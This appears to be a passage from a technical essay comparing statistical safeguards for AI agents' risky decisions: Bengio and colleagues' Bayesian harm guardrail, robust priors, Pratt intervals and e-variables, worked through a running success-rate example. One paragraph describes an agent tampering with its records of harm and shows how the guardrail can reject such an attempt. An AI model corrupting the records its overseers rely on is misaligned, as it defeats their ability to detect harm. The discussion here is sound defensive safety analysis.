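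The guardrail ranks theories by posterior weight and counts a theory as plausible if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the plausible set at all times and the guardrail never understates the true risk. The result does not require independent data, so it allows for an agent whose actions affect the data it observes.

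For independent data, Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule, which uses the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. With enough data, this theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true probability, but the theorem does not give the amount needed.

We can apply the plausible set to the running example by letting the theories be success rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. With equal prior weights and δ = 5%, α has to be just under 0.0005. After nine successes in ten trials, the lowest plausible rate is 0.46, well below the Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.606. It is lower partly because the guarantee is stronger and holds no matter when the agent looks at the data.

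Suppose the prior has the shape of the optimistic Beta(20, 1) and the true rate is 0.5. The true rate then has a prior weight of about one in 2.4 million, so α would have to be about two in 100 million for the guarantee to hold. An agent that keeps α at 0.0005 has no guarantee. Before any trials, the lowest rate it considers plausible is 0.73, so it would choose the untried option over the known one, which succeeds 62% of the time.

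Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The machine explodes if a reward is too high. The mean rewards depend on ten unknown binary numbers, so there are 1,024 theories, all with equal prior weight. A 95% guarantee therefore requires an α below 0.00005.

Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls, the guardrail with α near zero rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near one, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a guardrail that averages the harm probability over the posterior. The agent's prior was correct, because the experiment drew the true theory from it, but the worst-case approach still showed no clear advantage.

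With a large α, the guardrail's estimate met or exceeded the true risk more often than the theory guarantees. But it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, for which the guardrail was needed less. The open problems Bengio and colleagues list include limiting overcaution, finding cautious theories efficiently, and allowing for errors in the estimated posterior.

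An agent could also tamper with the records of harm. While the records are accurate, the theory that predicts actual harm and the theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the plausible set very probably contains both theories until the recording fails. If the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt. As with the pessimistic twin, this works because the worst case includes theories that the data cannot yet rule out.

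An agent can also build the set by changing the posterior weights instead of cutting off the least plausible models. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) uses the predictions implied by all reweightings of the agent's beliefs within a chosen limit. If a reweighting may multiply any posterior probability by at most 20, the uniform-prior agent's lowest predicted success rate after nine successes in ten is 0.571, which is the 5% CVaR of its posterior. The set shrinks as the posterior concentrates, even if it concentrates on a false model, so the paper adds a separate adjustment for models that may all be wrong.

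### Several priors at once

Robust Bayesian methods replace the single prior with a set of priors. The agent updates each one on the data and uses the worst result. For the five priors compared earlier, the 5% quantiles after nine successes in ten range from 0.524 to 0.851. The lowest comes from the sceptical Beta(5, 5), and an agent that decides by this lowest quantile keeps the known option.

The lowest bound is never above the bound from any one prior in the set. Average coverage over the problems the agent faces is therefore at least 95% if one of the proper priors in the set, or a mixture of them, describes those problems. The agent no longer has to know which prior or mixture is right, but the guarantee still requires that one of them is.

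Adding a prior that is far too optimistic doesn't change this bound, because the lowest quantile stays the same, but adding one that is far too pessimistic can make the bound useless. Adding Beta(1, 20), whose mean success rate is about 5%, lowers the lowest quantile from 0.524 to 0.19. If the agent includes every possible prior, the bound is zero whatever the data, because some prior is always concentrated near zero strongly enough to outweigh them.

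### Choosing a rule before the data or an action after them

With a set of priors, it also matters when the agent takes the worst case. If it chooses a complete rule before seeing the data, it minimises

max over priors π of [ average regret of the rule under π ],

where the average is over truths and datasets. If it waits for the dataset D and then chooses an action, it minimises

max over priors π of [ expected regret of the action under π, given D ].

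With one prior, minimising average regret before seeing the data leads to the same decisions as minimising it afterwards, because a rule's average regret is a sum over datasets and the agent can minimise each term separately. With several priors, the two procedures generally disagree, because the worst prior is the same for the whole rule before the data are seen but can differ for each dataset afterwards.

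The running example shows how large the disagreement can be. Suppose the agent considers only the sceptical Beta(5, 5) and the optimistic Beta(20, 1), and must pick one option outright. If it chooses a rule before the ten trials, the best rule is to switch after eight or more successes. The average regret of this rule is about 0.012 under the sceptical prior and about 0.007 under the optimistic prior. No rule can lower the larger figure, because this rule is already the best one for the sceptical prior.

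An agent that waits for the data switches after only five successes. At that count, switching has an expected regret of about 0.13 under the sceptical posterior, while staying has an expected regret of about 0.19 under the optimistic one. Before the trials, the optimistic prior gave only a 3% chance to seven or fewer successes, so those datasets hardly affected the average regret under that prior. Once such a dataset arrives, the agent gives the optimistic posterior full weight, even though the data have made the optimistic prior look doubtful.

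If the true rate is 0.5, switching after five successes has an expected regret of 0.075, compared with 0.007 for the rule chosen in advance. A badly wrong optimistic prior therefore does substantial harm here, although it did not affect the lowest quantile.

The two procedures differ most when the agent admits every prior. Choosing a rule in advance is then ordinary minimax regret, and the best cutoff is seven successes. If the agent instead chooses after seeing the data, it can learn nothing from them and switches with probability 38% whatever they are, as it would for an untried option. Committing in advance makes better use of the data, but it brings back the conflict that Lim and Park's criterion avoids, because the agent will want to abandon the rule after seeing some datasets.

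### Letting the prior decide where a bound is tight

A 95% confidence set contains every value that a 5% test does not reject. Each value has many valid tests, and the agent can use its prior to choose among them. In 1961 John Pratt showed that the intervals are shortest on average under the prior when the agent tests each value with the test most likely to reject it if the prior is right. Each test rejects a true value at most 5% of the time whatever the prior, so the set still contains the true value at least 95% of the time.

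For a normal estimate y with a standard error of one, the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 on either side of y and has length 3.92. If the prior puts all its probability on zero, Pratt's interval runs from the lower of 0 and y − 1.645 to the higher of 0 and y + 1.645. When the true value is zero, its average length is 3.33, which is 15% shorter. If the prior is badly wrong and the estimate is 5, Pratt's interval runs from 0 to 6.645, while the usual interval starts at 3.04. Pratt's interval is then much less informative, but its coverage is still 95%.

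A weaker prior reduces both the saving and the possible loss. In 2018, Chaoyu Yu and Peter Hoff extended the idea to data on many related groups, using the spread of the group means in place of a prior. Their intervals are shorter on average across groups and keep the same coverage for each group.

A prior offers little of this kind of help with a lower bound on a single option. If the estimate is normal, Andrews and Chen's theorem on most accurate bounds implies that no prior can improve on the usual lower confidence bound. Nearly the same is true of success counts. After nine successes in ten trials, no prior can raise the bound above the Clopper–Pearson value of 0.606 without breaking the guarantee, as long as the bound never falls when successes increase. So the agent keeps the known option even if it has excellent reasons to expect the new one to be better.

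A prior is more useful with many options, because the agent can divide the permitted error unequally among them. Suppose there are twenty options with normal estimates, and all twenty lower bounds must hold at once with probability 95%. If the agent divides the 5% equally, it subtracts 2.81 standard errors from each estimate. If it gives 4% to the option it expects to be best and divides the remaining 1% equally among the others, it subtracts 1.75 standard errors from that option's estimate and 3.28 from each of the others. If the agent guesses wrong, the bounds on the other options are about half a standard error lower than under equal division, but the coverage is unchanged.

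The same applies to whole policies. An agent can use a prior to shape Behzadian and colleagues' frequentist ambiguity sets without setting aside any records for that purpose. If the prior is wrong about which states matter, the sets will be the wrong shape and the bound will be looser, but the bound will still hold.

### Measuring each value against its own prior weight

Bengio and colleagues' guarantee fails under a bad prior because it compares every theory with one threshold, which has to be lower than the truth's unknown prior weight allows. The agent can avoid this by comparing each value with its own prior weight. For a candidate rate θ, let

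E(θ) = (probability of the data averaged over the prior) / (probability of the data under θ).

E(θ) is the prior density at θ divided by the posterior density at θ, wherever the prior density is positive. If θ is the true rate, E(θ) averages at most 1 over repeated datasets, whatever the prior, so it is 20 or more in at most 5% of them. Excluding every rate with an E(θ) of 20 or more therefore leaves a 95% confidence set. The next table gives the set's lower end after nine successes in ten trials.

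| Prior | 5% posterior quantile | Lower bound from E(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.636 | 0.455 |
| Beta(20, 1), optimistic | 0.851 | 0.510 |
| Beta(1, 20), very pessimistic | 0.193 | 0.116 |

All the bounds in the last column have at least 95% coverage at every true rate, but they are lower than the Clopper–Pearson bound, even under the prior that best suits the data. This method is more attractive where no exact bound exists or where the agent wants to check the data repeatedly.

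Statisticians call such a quantity an e-variable. Grünwald (2023), in *The E-Posterior*, uses 1/E(θ) roughly as a Bayesian uses posterior weights. The agent multiplies each action's loss under every possible truth θ by 1/E(θ) and picks the action whose largest product is smallest. That product is the certified loss. Andrews and Chen explain that, unlike a 95% bound, it guarantees that the ratio of actual to certified loss averages at most 1 for every truth. An agent who takes the chosen action only when its certified loss is at most C, the known loss of a default action, and otherwise takes the default, has an expected loss of at most 2C, even if losses have no upper limit.

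### From coverage to belief

These methods protect the coverage of a bound, but an agent still needs a reason to act on it. Andrews and Chen mention Erol and Vohra's *Coverage guarantees as ambiguity sets* (2026) as recent work that aims to reconcile confidence sets with Bayesian decisions. A simple way to connect the two is to allow every belief that gives the confidence set at least 95% probability. The worst such belief puts 95% on the lower bound and 5% on a success rate of zero. After nine successes in ten, the new option's worst expected success rate is 0.95 × 0.606 = 0.576, so the agent stays with the old option. After ten successes in ten, it is 0.704, so the agent switches.

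This assumes that 95% is still a reasonable belief after seeing the data, which was false in the example of the two bubbles above the lost submersible. *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals* proposes sets that partly solve this problem. After seeing such a set, an agent can assign it the stated probability, though not necessarily after studying the full dataset. This would suit a decision-maker who receives only a summary from an analyst.

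Andrews and Chen consider such a decision-maker who also has their own prior, and who minimises a weighted average of expected loss under that prior and worst-case expected loss. The decision-maker sees only a 95% certificate r for the recommended action, and can always take the default action with loss C. The prior is moderately optimistic, in that the recommended action has a lower expected loss under it than the default until r reaches some level above C.

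If accepting recommendations is worthwhile at all, the best rule is to accept whenever r is at most C and reject once r reaches the level at which the prior no longer favours the action. Between these levels, the rule is to accept with probability b/(r − C), or always if this exceeds one. Here b is the extra expected loss the decision-maker will risk even if the certificate holds, and it shrinks as they give more weight to the worst case.

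In the running example, C is 0.38, and the certificate after nine successes is 1 − 0.606 = 0.394, slightly too high for the plain rule. With b = 0.006, the decision-maker would accept the new option 42% of the time. The limit on the expected failure rate rises from 41.1% to 41.7% and holds even if the prior is badly wrong.
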